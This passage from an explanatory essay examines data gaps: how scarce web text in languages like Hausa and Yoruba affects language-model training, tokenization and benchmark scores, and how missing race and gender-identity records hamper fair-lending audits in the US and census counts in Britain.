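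A lender can reduce its losses by choosing test borrowers only from applicants it narrowly rejected, though it then learns nothing about people further below the cut-off. Borrowers also take a risk, because defaulting on a test loan leaves them with debt and a damaged credit record, which could make the next loan harder to get. Small loans and lenient terms would limit the harm, and regulators could require lenders to share the cost of the test loans, since all of them would benefit from the results.

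### Rent, bank accounts and other new data

Another approach is to give the model new facts about people with thin files. Many people who have never borrowed pay rent every month, and a bank account shows whether someone's income covers their bills. A simulation by Blattner and Nelson offers some indirect support for using such information. The gap in mistaken rejections between groups grew when lenders saw only the credit score, and not facts such as an applicant's debts relative to income.

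In their one direct test of alternative credit data, they added records of payday loans, which are small, expensive short-term loans that the main credit bureaus usually do not cover. The accuracy gap between groups did not shrink. One likely reason is that people who use payday loans often have overdue debts in their ordinary files too, so the extra records add little new information. Rent and bank records could work better because they cover people who have never borrowed, but lenders should test this for each group before relying on it.

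More precise information also hurts some applicants. In the simulation with more precise scores, approvals of low-income applicants hardly rose, partly because lenders stopped approving some people they had approved by mistake. Some of those people would be better off without a loan they could not repay. New data can also be misleading. A tenant who withholds rent because the heating is broken may appear in the records as someone who does not pay.

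Lenders could agree to count only on-time payments, so that sharing rent records never lowers a score. Even then, they might begin to suspect applicants who share nothing of hiding something. Bank records are also far more revealing than a credit file, since they can include payments to a pharmacy, a church or a trade union. An applicant with a long credit history can refuse to share their bank records and still get a loan, while someone with a thin file may have no other way to qualify.

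## Languages with little written text online

Developers of language models have too little text in languages that people speak every day but seldom write online, much as lenders have too little data on people who have rarely borrowed. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text in trillions of words, many of them from the web. A language with tens of millions of speakers can therefore be almost absent from its training data.

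### From web page to training text

Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and lets anyone download them. It collected 2.16 billion pages in October 2026. A crawler starts from a list of addresses and follows links, so it tends to miss sites that few others link to. It also misses private conversations, so it finds little text in a language that people mostly write in private messaging groups. Anthropic's own crawler does not open pages that need a password or a sign-in, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

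Software then identifies the language of each page. The detector that Common Crawl uses can identify 160 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and it checks only ordinary web pages, not formats such as PDF. Even a good detector is unreliable for rare languages. Suppose a crawl of one billion pages includes 20,000 in one rare language. The detector recognises 95 percent of them, or 19,000, but wrongly gives the same label to one in 10,000 of the other pages, which adds about 100,000. About 84 percent of the pages with that label are then in the wrong language. Engineers can set the detector to label only pages it scores as more certain, but they will lose genuine pages too, especially those that mix two languages.

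The next step is a quality filter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules behind C4, an English collection that Google engineers made from an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The engineers kept only pages that a detector judged at least 99 percent likely to be English. They deleted lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, and then deleted whole pages with fewer than five sentences. Such rules remove menus and advertisements but can also remove poems, lists and short posts. They also don't transfer easily to other languages. Amharic, for example, has its own full stop.

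Finally, engineers remove duplicates, so that a model doesn't memorise text that appears on thousands of sites. This could remove a large share of a small language's pages if its few websites mostly copy the same news stories or religious texts.

### Pages compared with speakers

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column shows the first share divided by the second.

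| Language | Pages (percent) | Speakers (percent) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has the most web pages, but Japanese and German have more per speaker. Arabic has fewer than a tenth as many per speaker as English.

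Many African and South Asian languages have far less text online than Arabic. Keenable's automatically generated report *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* quotes Common Crawl's statistics for a 2026 crawl in which 0.0127 percent of pages were in Gujarati and 0.0046 percent in Amharic. In a crawl the size of October's, Amharic's share would be about 100,000 pages.

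Collections that engineers have filtered show the same shortage. FineWeb-2, a widely used collection from the AI company Hugging Face, holds over four billion documents in languages other than English. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, calculate that 13.3 percent of these are in Russian and less than 0.5 percent are in all African languages combined. MADLAD, another filtered collection, has 630 megabytes of text in Hausa, a West African language with 77 million speakers, and 239 megabytes in Yoruba, which has 46 million (*AfrIFact*, 2026). The Yoruba text amounts to about five bytes, or one short word, per speaker.

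When a language has so little text, a few publishers can supply much of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state-funded media produced 7 percent of FineWeb-2's Hausa pages, mostly from independent public broadcasters, and 5 to 18 percent of pages in several other small languages. The choice of publisher can affect what a model learns. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words near mentions of "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4. The share of positive words was 7.5 percentage points higher for "Jewish" in the whole collection and 4.5 points higher in its New York Times articles, but its Al Jazeera articles showed no gap.

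### Why the gap persists

A language's number of speakers does not explain how much attention it gets. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) counted research papers on African languages and found 84 on Yoruba but 73 on Hausa, which has far more speakers. It attributes such differences to institutional support, language policy and existing data. Companies also consider how much customers can spend, so 77 million Hausa speakers may be a smaller market than 10 million Swedish speakers.

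Colonial rule also affected which languages people write. Schools, courts and ministries in many former colonies still work in English, French or Portuguese, and people tend to write in the language they learned to write at school. Hausa writers used Ajami, an Arabic-based script, for centuries before British administrators promoted Latin letters. Older Ajami texts are of little use to a model trained only on the Latin script.

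English from some former colonies is scarce online too. In a sample of C4's pages, Dodge and colleagues found that Nigeria hosted 0.03 percent as many pages as the United States, and India 3.4 percent as many, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Some Nigerian and Indian pages were probably hosted abroad, which would make the true gap smaller.

Many communities pass on news, stories and practical knowledge mainly by speech. Transcribing an hour of speech takes several hours of skilled work. At six hours of work per hour of speech, 1,000 hours of radio would take one person about three years of full-time work. Some languages also lack an agreed spelling, which slows the work further.

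Existing data may also stay unpublished. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the missing data layer and a potential solution* that Latin American companies and universities hold useful datasets but gain nothing by releasing them. The paper offers no measurements, and Daniel and colleagues are promoting their own data-sharing site, but their argument fits the first of Ọnụọha's reasons for missing datasets, weak incentives.

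Cost is an obstacle here, unlike on Broadway, but it doesn't fully explain the missing data. Technology companies have paid for data in richer languages, and African volunteers with much less money have built datasets in their own languages.

### C4's list of banned words

Filtering can make some kinds of English scarce in a dataset, even though English text is plentiful. After applying their other rules, C4's makers deleted every page that contained a word from a list of more than 400, whatever else the page contained. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, engineers at the stock-photo company Shutterstock had written the list to keep offensive words out of search suggestions. When the list is used that way, a banned word removes only one suggestion rather than a whole page.

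Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without this step. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. This was 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text, because long documents are more likely to contain a listed word. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics.

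They then measured whether documents that mentioned particular groups of people were removed more often than chance would predict. Mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal, ahead of race, religion and gender. The researchers read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22 percent of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 percent of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

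The list removed 42 percent of documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The dialect labels came from a model trained on 60 million tweets and American census data. They are rough, because a model trained on tweets may label a formal article by a Black author as White-aligned.

Most of the shortage of African American English in C4 came from what people publish on the web, what the crawler found and the earlier filters, which had already discarded 86 percent of the English text. The word list had a smaller effect. Only 0.07 percent of the final documents are in that dialect, and if the list removed 42 percent of the dialect documents that reached it, their share before that step was still only about 0.11 percent. The requirement of 99 percent certainty that a page is English may also have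 removed some dialect writing, though the audit did not test this.

Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on C4 to do worse on text by and about the people it leaves out. They did not train models on C4 with and without the word-list filter to measure the effect.

### What later collections do differently

Dodge and colleagues advised against filtering with word lists, and many later collections use other methods. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes lists of banned websites, which remove pornographic sites without deleting medical pages that contain the same words. FineWeb-2's developers adjusted their filtering rules for each language instead of applying English rules to all of them. Other developers train a classifier to recognise good writing, but it can reproduce the tastes of whoever chose its examples and is harder to inspect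 than a word list.

Outsiders could audit C4 because Google had published how it was built. Anthropic's system card lists duplicate removal and classification among its filtering methods but doesn't describe the rules, so nobody outside the company can repeat the audit on Claude's training data.

In 2024, Common Crawl acknowledged that its data had always been biased towards English and asked volunteers to suggest websites in other languages. By September 2025, it had added over 4,700 addresses from 67 people. Each address can lead a crawler to many pages, but 67 volunteers are few for a project that covers the world's languages. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduced a benchmark, built with language communities, that tests how well language detectors identify 109 languages on real web pages.

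### Paying more for the same sentence

A language with little text online can also cost more to use with a model. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens. To build the vocabulary, engineers usually start with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Software finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges it into a new piece, and repeats this until the vocabulary has perhaps 200,000 entries. Common English words become single tokens, while words from a language that is rare in the sample remain split into several.

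*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) includes the same question in English and Hausa, with ten words in each version. In the question, NPC stands for Nigeria's National Population Commission. A tokenizer could have a token for every English word in the question, but only pieces of up to three characters for Hausa.

| Language | The question, split into tokens | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
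| English | What · does · NPC · stand · for · in · Nigeria · 's · population · statistics · system · ? | 12 |
| Hausa | Men · ene · ma' · ana · r · NPC · a · tsa · rin · kid · idd · iga · r · yaw · an · jam · a'a · na · Naj · eri · ya · ? | 22 |

Companies usually charge developers by the token. If English averages 1.2 tokens per word and Hausa 2.2, a million words would cost $12 in English and $22 in Hausa at $10 per million tokens. The context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, is also measured in tokens. A window of 200,000 tokens would hold about 167,000 English words but only 91,000 Hausa words. Answers in Hausa would also take longer, because models write one token at a time.

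When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in several languages. Its older tokenizer needed 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati, whose letters each take up three bytes. The new one, with a vocabulary about twice as large, needed 24 and 33. The Gujarati greeting went from 5.4 times as many tokens as the English one to 1.4 times, although the web had hardly more Gujarati text than before. Engineers can therefore fix most of the difference in token counts without waiting for new data.

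### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best models now do almost as well in some under-served languages as in English, at least on exam questions. The versions of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page online in October 2025 and November 2026 report scores on translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The table shows each model's score as a percentage of its own English score. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model.

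| Language | Opus 4 (2025) | Fable 5.2 (2026) | Haiku 3.5 (2025) | Haiku 5.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 97.7 | 99.6 | 95.3 | 97.7 |
| Hindi | 96.7 | 99.4 | 80.1 | 96.6 |
| Bengali | 95.2 | 99.2 | 72.9 | 95.4 |
| Swahili | 89.5 | 99.2 | 64.7 | 94.0 |
| Yoruba | 78.9 | 98.5 | 46.1 | 87.0 |

The gap between Yoruba and English shrank from 21 to 1.5 percent in the strongest models listed, and from 54 to 13 percent in the small model. People who can afford only the cheaper model therefore still get noticeably worse results in Yoruba.

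The two years are not strictly comparable. Anthropic used different translations of the test, and it ran the 2026 models at their highest effort setting, which costs more than lower settings. Ratios also move towards 100 percent as models approach a perfect score in every language. None of this seems likely to explain a change as large as Haiku's.

Azime and colleagues tested models available in 2025 on a benchmark that covers a wider range of tasks in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. In the African languages, it was nearly as good as in English at recognising what a user wanted (84.4 against 87.8) but much worse at mathematics (59.9 against 82.4). Gemma 3, a smaller model that anyone can download, came close to GPT-4.1 in English, with an average of 79.5, but averaged only 52.6 in the African languages. A model's English score is therefore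 a poor guide to how well it will work in these languages.

### Knowing Yoruba without knowing Nigeria

A translated exam measures whether a model can use what it knows in another language, but not whether it knows much about the places where people speak that language. Afolabi and colleagues measured the two separately with 100 questions about population and health, such as a country's fertility rate. They asked each question about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Eight models answered without looking anything up. The table gives their average accuracy in percent.

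| Language of the question | About the US | About Britain | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2 | 49.2 | 20.1 |
| Yoruba | 26.6 | 27.5 | 11.2 |

Accuracy fell by 29 points when questions in English were about Nigeria instead of Britain, and by another 9 when the questions about Nigeria were in Yoruba instead of English. The three strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66 and 79 percent on the American and British questions in English, but none scored above 31 percent on Nigeria in any language. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 answered questions about Britain and America almost as accurately in Nigerian languages as in English, which fits their developers' progress on translated exams. Their scores on Nigeria were low because they had learned few Nigerian statistics.

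Letting the models answer Yoruba questions in English raised average accuracy for Nigeria by only 1.9 points, so trouble writing in Yoruba explains little of the gap. Some models may still have misunderstood the Yoruba questions, since they did better when the question itself was in English.

With 100 questions, each score could be off by about nine points, so small differences between languages or models mean little. The test is also narrow, since 81 of the Nigerian answers came from one health survey, published in 2025. Afolabi and colleagues argue that the survey's recent publication does not explain the low scores, because scores were just as low on questions about the 2006 census, but there were only three such questions.

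A larger test supports their main finding. Claude Opus 5 answered questions in English about all 54 African countries and got 96 percent right on culture and 98 percent on politics, but 26 percent on statistics. A benchmark limited to capitals, leaders and landmarks would have overstated its knowledge of Africa.

Governments collected and published these statistics, so they are not missing datasets in Ọnụọha's sense. Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn few of them because they appear in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. British and American figures also appear in tables, but journalists probably repeat them in articles more often. If this is right, the easiest remedy is to let models search the official tables when someone asks, which doesn't require training them on more Yoruba text.

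### Whose ratings train an assistant

After a model has learned from web text, developers train it to be a helpful assistant. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer, A, and the other ten, from a country where bluntness is rude, prefer B. The formula fits their choices when r_A exceeds r_B by about 2.2. The assistant then learns to give the higher-scoring answer, so it becomes blunt with everybody. The data includes the ten raters' views, but they have almost no effect on the assistant's behaviour unless the reward model also receives information about who is asking.

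Developers disclose little about their raters. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that more than 96 percent of the data was in English. Anthropic's 2026 system card says that workers hired through data platforms choose between answers and test safety, but its section on these workers does not give their countries or languages. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any Hausa speakers helped decide what counts as a good answer in Hausa.

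### Safety data in French, Swahili and Hausa

Developers also need examples of harmful content to teach an assistant what to avoid and to test whether it has learned. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit of 20 public datasets that covered French, Swahili or Hausa. (Chialuka Onuoha is a different person from the artist Mimi Ọnụọha.) The researchers judged each language within a dataset separately, because a dataset advertised as covering 14 languages may have only a few hundred translated sentences in one of them.

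In the table, "original" means that at least some of the material was first written in that language.

| Type of content | French | Swahili | Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Original | Original | Original |
| Harassment | Original | Original | Original |
| Self-harm | Original | Translated and adapted | None |
| Sexual content | Original | Translated and adapted | Translated |
| Extremism | Translated | Original, in part | None |
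| Misinformation | Translated | Original | Translated or generated |

French and Swahili each have original material in four categories, and Hausa has it in two. No dataset in the audit has any Hausa material on self-harm, even in translation. People often speak of self-harm indirectly, so a translation from English may miss the expressions a Hausa speaker would use.

The amount of text online does not fully explain these gaps. Swahili has original data on misinformation because researchers collected Swahili political tweets around an election, while French has no such data. Interest from local researchers can evidently make up for a shortage of web text, at least on one subject.

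The number of datasets overstates how well Swahili is served. The audit found ten datasets or tests with Swahili material and eight with French, but four of the Swahili ones reuse many of the same tweets with different labels. Some reported Hausa data is not publicly available. One set of 17,150 labelled tweets was announced but never released, and another dataset's public version has 300 Hausa items instead of the 986 its paper describes.

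The audit covered public datasets, and companies may have private ones that fill some of the gaps. One person assessed each dataset, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

### Collecting text and speech

Some of the best data comes from people who speak the language. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, helped create two datasets of labeled tweets: AfriSenti, for sentiment, and AfriHate, for hateful and abusive language. In the Hausa part of AfriHate, agreement between annotators was 0.75, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, which is quite good for such a subjective task.

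These collections are valuable for testing models and training them on particular tasks, but they are too small to teach a model a whole language. AfriSenti has 22,155 Hausa tweets, or about 440,000 words if each tweet averages twenty. MADLAD's 630 megabytes of Hausa web text contain roughly 100 million words, and English collections contain hundreds of billions.

Speech could supply much more text, since a good speech recogniser can transcribe radio programmes and interviews at little cost. *DONDO* (2026) offers free speech-recognition models that could serve about 115 million first-language speakers of African languages, or 290 million people including second-language speakers. These figures don't measure how accurately the models transcribe.

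A speech recogniser can also introduce a new gap. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* that speech collections favour prestigious ways of speaking, and that recognisers often make more errors with other dialects. A language model trained on automatic transcripts will learn those errors too. Communities may also want to control their recordings, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media does.

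### Learning from related languages

A model can apply what it has learned in one language to another. Nigerian Pidgin has only about 1,600 Wikipedia articles, fewer than Hausa, Igbo or Yoruba. But in tests by Afolabi and colleagues, switching a question about Nigeria from English to Pidgin lowered scores by less than 3 points, compared with 9 for Yoruba. Pidgin takes most of its vocabulary from English, so a model trained on English has already learned many of its words. Yoruba has no close relative with as much text online as English.

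Extra training in a language does not necessarily teach a model facts about the country where people speak it. N-ATLaS, a small Nigerian model, had extra training on about 200,000 examples each in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. It answered 12 percent of the questions about Nigeria correctly in Hausa, 8 percent in Yoruba and 6 percent in Igbo, although its developers' raters had judged its Igbo better than its Yoruba. These results don't show that the extra training was useless, because Afolabi and colleagues did not test the same model without it, and the strongest models in the study are probably far larger.

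### Translated and generated text

Machine translation is the quickest way to produce more text in a language that has little, and a language model can also write new text. The results can teach a model useful vocabulary and grammar, but both methods work worst for languages with the least original text, because the translation or writing model had little to learn from.

Onuoha and colleagues found uneven translation quality in UbuntuGuard, a 2026 safety dataset whose makers machine-translated English material into ten African languages. They scored the translations automatically and set a pass mark of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4, but the makers released the Hausa documents anyway. The Hausa dialogues scored 93.3, so the failure was specific to formal documents. Both languages received the same checks, with one native speaker reviewing twenty samples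 in each, but this was not enough for Hausa. A developer who read only that the dataset covered ten languages would not know that the Hausa documents had failed.

Machine translations can also enter training data unnoticed. Google's patent site supplied more text to C4 than any other website, and over a tenth of the patents came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English. Many of those had probably been machine-translated, and some older ones had probably been scanned with software that misreads letters. A few bad pages matter little among C4's 156 billion English tokens, but they could be a large part of what a model learns in a language with very little original text. If people publish that model's output online, the next crawl will collect the errors again.

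Even a perfect translation keeps the subject matter of the original. An American exam question about constitutional law is still about American law when translated into Yoruba, and an English list of harmful topics may omit an insult that matters only in Kano. Afolabi and colleagues avoided this by having native speakers at a Nigerian university write the questions in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Pidgin first, then translate them into English.

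## Unrecorded race, sexual orientation and gender identity

An American car lender that wants to know whether its model is fair to Black applicants usually can't tell which applicants are Black, because the rules forbid it to ask. Race is a protected attribute, meaning the law bans discrimination based on it, and many countries also protect sexual orientation and gender identity. The records needed to detect such discrimination often have no column for any of these attributes.

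### A gap that nobody can see

An auditor calculates a group's loan approval rate by dividing the number of members who were approved by the number who applied. Both counts require knowing who belongs to the group, so the auditor can't get either from a log that omits group membership, even if it records every decision.

Leaving race out of a model doesn't make its decisions independent of race. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use race as an input and treats all applicants from the same neighbourhood alike. The lender receives 100 applications from each of three neighbourhoods.

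| Neighbourhood | Applicants in Group A | Applicants in Group B | Approved (percent of each group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Centre | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| South | 10 | 90 | 90 |

The model approves 89 of the 150 applicants in Group A (59 percent) and 121 of the 150 in Group B (81 percent). The 21-point gap may reflect real differences in repayment or old decisions by prejudiced loan officers. The lender's own records contain only the last column, so nobody there has a reason to investigate the cause.

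*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applicants. The program imitated earlier admissions decisions and, like the staff who made them, discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. The application form had no question about race, but surnames and places of birth indicated it. Modern models can infer a patient's race from much subtler clues, such as features of a chest X-ray.

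To delete every input that stands in for race, engineers would first have to find those inputs by comparing them with recorded race, which the dataset lacks.

### Why most American lenders may not ask

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lending discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, national origin and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B, which puts the act into practice, also bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a manual from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator.

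Mortgages are the main exception. Since 1977, lenders have had to record the race and sex of people who apply for loans to buy or refinance a home. The same bank may not ask about race when someone applies for a car loan. The first of the checks used for Broadway rules out difficulty as the reason for the missing records, since lenders already collect the same information in the same way for mortgages.

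The ban is meant to protect applicants by making it harder for loan officers to hold their race against them. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2003) recounts how the Board, which wrote the rule, repeatedly considered dropping the ban. It proposed this in 1995 but gave up the following year, citing the political sensitivity of the issue. In 1999 it proposed letting lenders collect the data voluntarily, and more than 600 commenters responded on that point. The Justice Department and most of the federal bank regulators were in favour, and most lenders were against.

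Lenders argued that some customers would find the question offensive, that unreliable data could lead to lawsuits, and that voluntary collection would soon become compulsory. Several said they would not collect the data even if the Board allowed it. The Board kept the ban in 2003 because it feared that some lenders would ask only certain applicants or use the answers to discriminate, and that data collected without common standards would be of little use.

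These are serious reasons, but the ban also helps lenders that discriminate. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment can't compare her result with those of similar applicants of another race, and neither can a regulator. Honest lenders benefit too, because there is no data that could be misread in court. Ọnụọha's fourth reason, that nonexistence can be an advantage, applies here to both the applicant and the lender.

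*Fair Lending* (2008), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office, describes how missing data makes lending discrimination harder to investigate. Most of the studies it reviewed suggested that discrimination may play a role in some nonmortgage lending. For example, Black business owners were refused loans more often or paid higher interest than white owners with similar risks. But the studies' main source was a survey of borrowers, which could not show which lenders were responsible. Examiners inspecting a particular bank sometimes had to assume from an applicant's surname that she was Hispanic.

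Some researchers told GAO that the ban on recording applicants' race did little to prevent discrimination in small business lending, because loan officers often meet applicants in person. Staff at an online lender don't meet applicants, so under the ban they are less likely to know an applicant's race, but the lender's model can still infer race from an address.

Most of the experts agreed with the Board that voluntary data would be of limited use. Only lenders with good records would volunteer, so the data would be missing not at random. Compulsory collection would avoid this, but lenders would have to pay for software, storage and training, and might pass some of the cost on to borrowers.

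In 2003 the Board created one exception, which lets a lender ask about race to test its own compliance with the act, as long as it keeps the answers apart from loan files and away from anyone who decides on loans. If the lender finds a probable violation and corrects it, neither the government nor an applicant who sues can obtain the results. Congress had introduced this privilege in 1996 to encourage candid testing. It gives lenders a safe way to find unequal treatment, but the records remain unavailable to everyone else.

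### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Regulators and researchers who lack race data often estimate it. The usual method combines census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race and on where people of each race live. It combines them using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Suppose there are only two groups, A and B, and census tables show that 60 percent of people with an applicant's surname belong to A and 40 percent to B. The applicant lives in a small district that is home to 0.2 percent of all members of A and 0.1 percent of all members of B. The probability that the applicant belongs to A is

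P(A | surname, address) = (0.6 × 0.002) / (0.6 × 0.002 + 0.4 × 0.001) = 0.0012 / 0.0016 = 0.75

The address is twice as likely for a member of A as for a member of B, so it doubles the odds from 3:2 to 3:1. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. This is not quite true, because families with the same name and background often settle near one another. Surnames also identify Hispanic and Asian Americans much better than they distinguish Black from white Americans, who share many surnames.

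An auditor could give each applicant a weight of 0.75 in Group A and 0.25 in Group B, and compare weighted approval rates. This can hide discrimination between neighbours. Suppose 100 applicants each have a probability of 0.75 of belonging to A, and another 100 have a probability of 0.25. The probabilities are right, so each group has 100 members. The lender approves 60 percent of A and 80 percent of B in both places. It therefore approves 65 applicants in the first hundred (45 from A and 20 from B) and 75 in the second (15 from A and 60 from B). The weighted approval rate for Group A is

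(0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 75) / 100 = 67.5 percent

The same sum for Group B gives 72.5 percent. The auditor finds a gap of 5 points instead of the real 20 because the method gives neighbours with the same surname the same weights, whatever their race.

Another shortcut, counting applicants as members of a group only if their probability of belonging to it is at least 0.8, can exaggerate the gap. Applied by neighbourhood to the earlier table, this rule labels everyone in the North as A and everyone in the South as B, and drops the Centre. The estimated approval rates are then 50 and 90 percent, a gap of 40 points instead of 21. The gap grows because the rule keeps only people from the most segregated neighbourhoods, where approval rates differ most.

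In 2019 Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues tested both approaches on real mortgage applications, which record race, using location as the proxy. Cut-offs generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off, while weights tended to understate it. A regulator and a bank using different methods could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether there is a problem with the same loans.

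### Bounds instead of guesses

Some newer methods report the whole range of disparities that the evidence allows. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, start with a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations and a census that shows the ethnic make-up of each occupation. The approval rate for an ethnic group is

P(approved | group) = Σ P(approved | savings, occupation) × P(savings, occupation | group)

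where the sum runs over every combination of savings and occupation. The bank's model supplies the first factor. Nobody knows the second, because no single dataset has both savings and ethnicity, but the two datasets together limit what it can be.

In a hypothetical group of 100 clerks, 80 have savings and 50 belong to an ethnic minority. A bank approves everyone with savings and no one else. It approves 60 percent of the minority if all 20 clerks without savings belong to it, and 100 percent if none do. The same range applies to the other 50 clerks, so the minority's approval rate could be anywhere from 40 percentage points lower than theirs to 40 points higher.

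The bank can't tell from a range this wide whether it has a problem, but the range does reflect what is unknown. The range narrows when the shared variable better predicts either savings or ethnicity. If every clerk had savings, for example, the gap would have to be zero.

Ramineni and colleagues tested their method on 25,000 simulated cases in which they knew the real disparity, and the range always contained it. They also used the average of all the possible disparities as a single estimate. Its errors nearly cancelled out across all cases, with a mean of −0.2 percentage points, but they had a spread of about 15 points, so the average is unreliable for any one bank. The simulated cases had only three facts per person, each with two possible values. A real lender has hundreds of facts per person, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of facts.

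### American lending rules in 2026

A regulator can look for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more, without a good enough business reason. Statistics by race are useful evidence of disparate treatment and essential to proving disparate impact.

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers Regulation B, issued a rule that removes disparate impact from the regulation. The rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, reports that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains that the bureau does not read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's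 ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race as referring to an action's effects.

On that reading, the lender in the three-neighbourhood example would not break the act unless it meant to disadvantage Group A, even if nothing about repayment justified the gap. The rule removes one of lenders' main reasons to test for such gaps, though it doesn't forbid testing. Mortgage lenders still have another reason, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

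The rule has led to two lawsuits. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. Two of the four, the companies BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders test for discrimination. Rouzer (2026) announced the second lawsuit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed it in federal court in Boston on 29 October.

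One of the gaps GAO described may slowly close. In 2010 Congress required lenders to collect data on small business applicants, including the race and sex of the owners. The CFPB revised its rule for this requirement in 2026, changing which lenders and loans it covers, what counts as a small business and which facts lenders must report. Covered lenders have until 1 January 2028 to comply, more than seventeen years after Congress passed the law. KPMG notes that the revision changes little in practice for now, because litigation and postponed deadlines had already delayed the previous version. Lenders will still not collect such data for car loans and credit cards.

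### Asking about gender identity

Statisticians in England and Wales were allowed to ask about gender identity but found the question hard to word. The 2021 census was the first there to include one: "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at birth?" The question was voluntary and for people aged 16 and over. About 262,000 people, or 0.5 percent, answered no, and 6 percent gave no answer.

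The local figures showed higher shares of transgender people in Newham and Brent, two London boroughs where many residents speak English as a second language, than in Brighton, which is known for its large gay and transgender population. The sociologist Michael Biggs argued that some people had misunderstood the question's rather complicated wording. In 2024 the Office for National Statistics accepted that the figures should not be accredited official statistics, and it now labels them "in development".

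When a group is small, even rare mistakes by everyone else can distort its numbers. About 45 million people answered yes. If one in 500 of the people who should have answered yes ticked the wrong box, the mistakes would add about 91,000 people to the transgender count, a third of everyone recorded as transgender. An audit based on such records would understate any harm. Suppose a model is right for 60 percent of transgender people and 90 percent of everyone else. If a third of the people labelled transgender are not, the model's measured accuracy for the group is 70 percent, and the measured gap is 20 points instead of 30.

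Scotland's 2022 census asked more directly whether people considered themselves trans or had a trans history, and 0.44 percent said yes. This is close to the English and Welsh figure, which may therefore be roughly right overall. That figure may still be unreliable for particular places and groups, where an auditor needs it to be accurate.

The question on sexual orientation was easier to understand, but people may have had more reason to avoid it. About 1.5 million people (3.2 percent) described themselves as gay, lesbian, bisexual or another minority orientation, and 3.6 million did not answer. If a tenth of those who did not answer belonged to a sexual minority, the true total would be nearly 1.9 million. The answers are probably missing not at random, since a gay teenager whose parents fill in the form has a reason to skip the question.

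### Removal of American federal data

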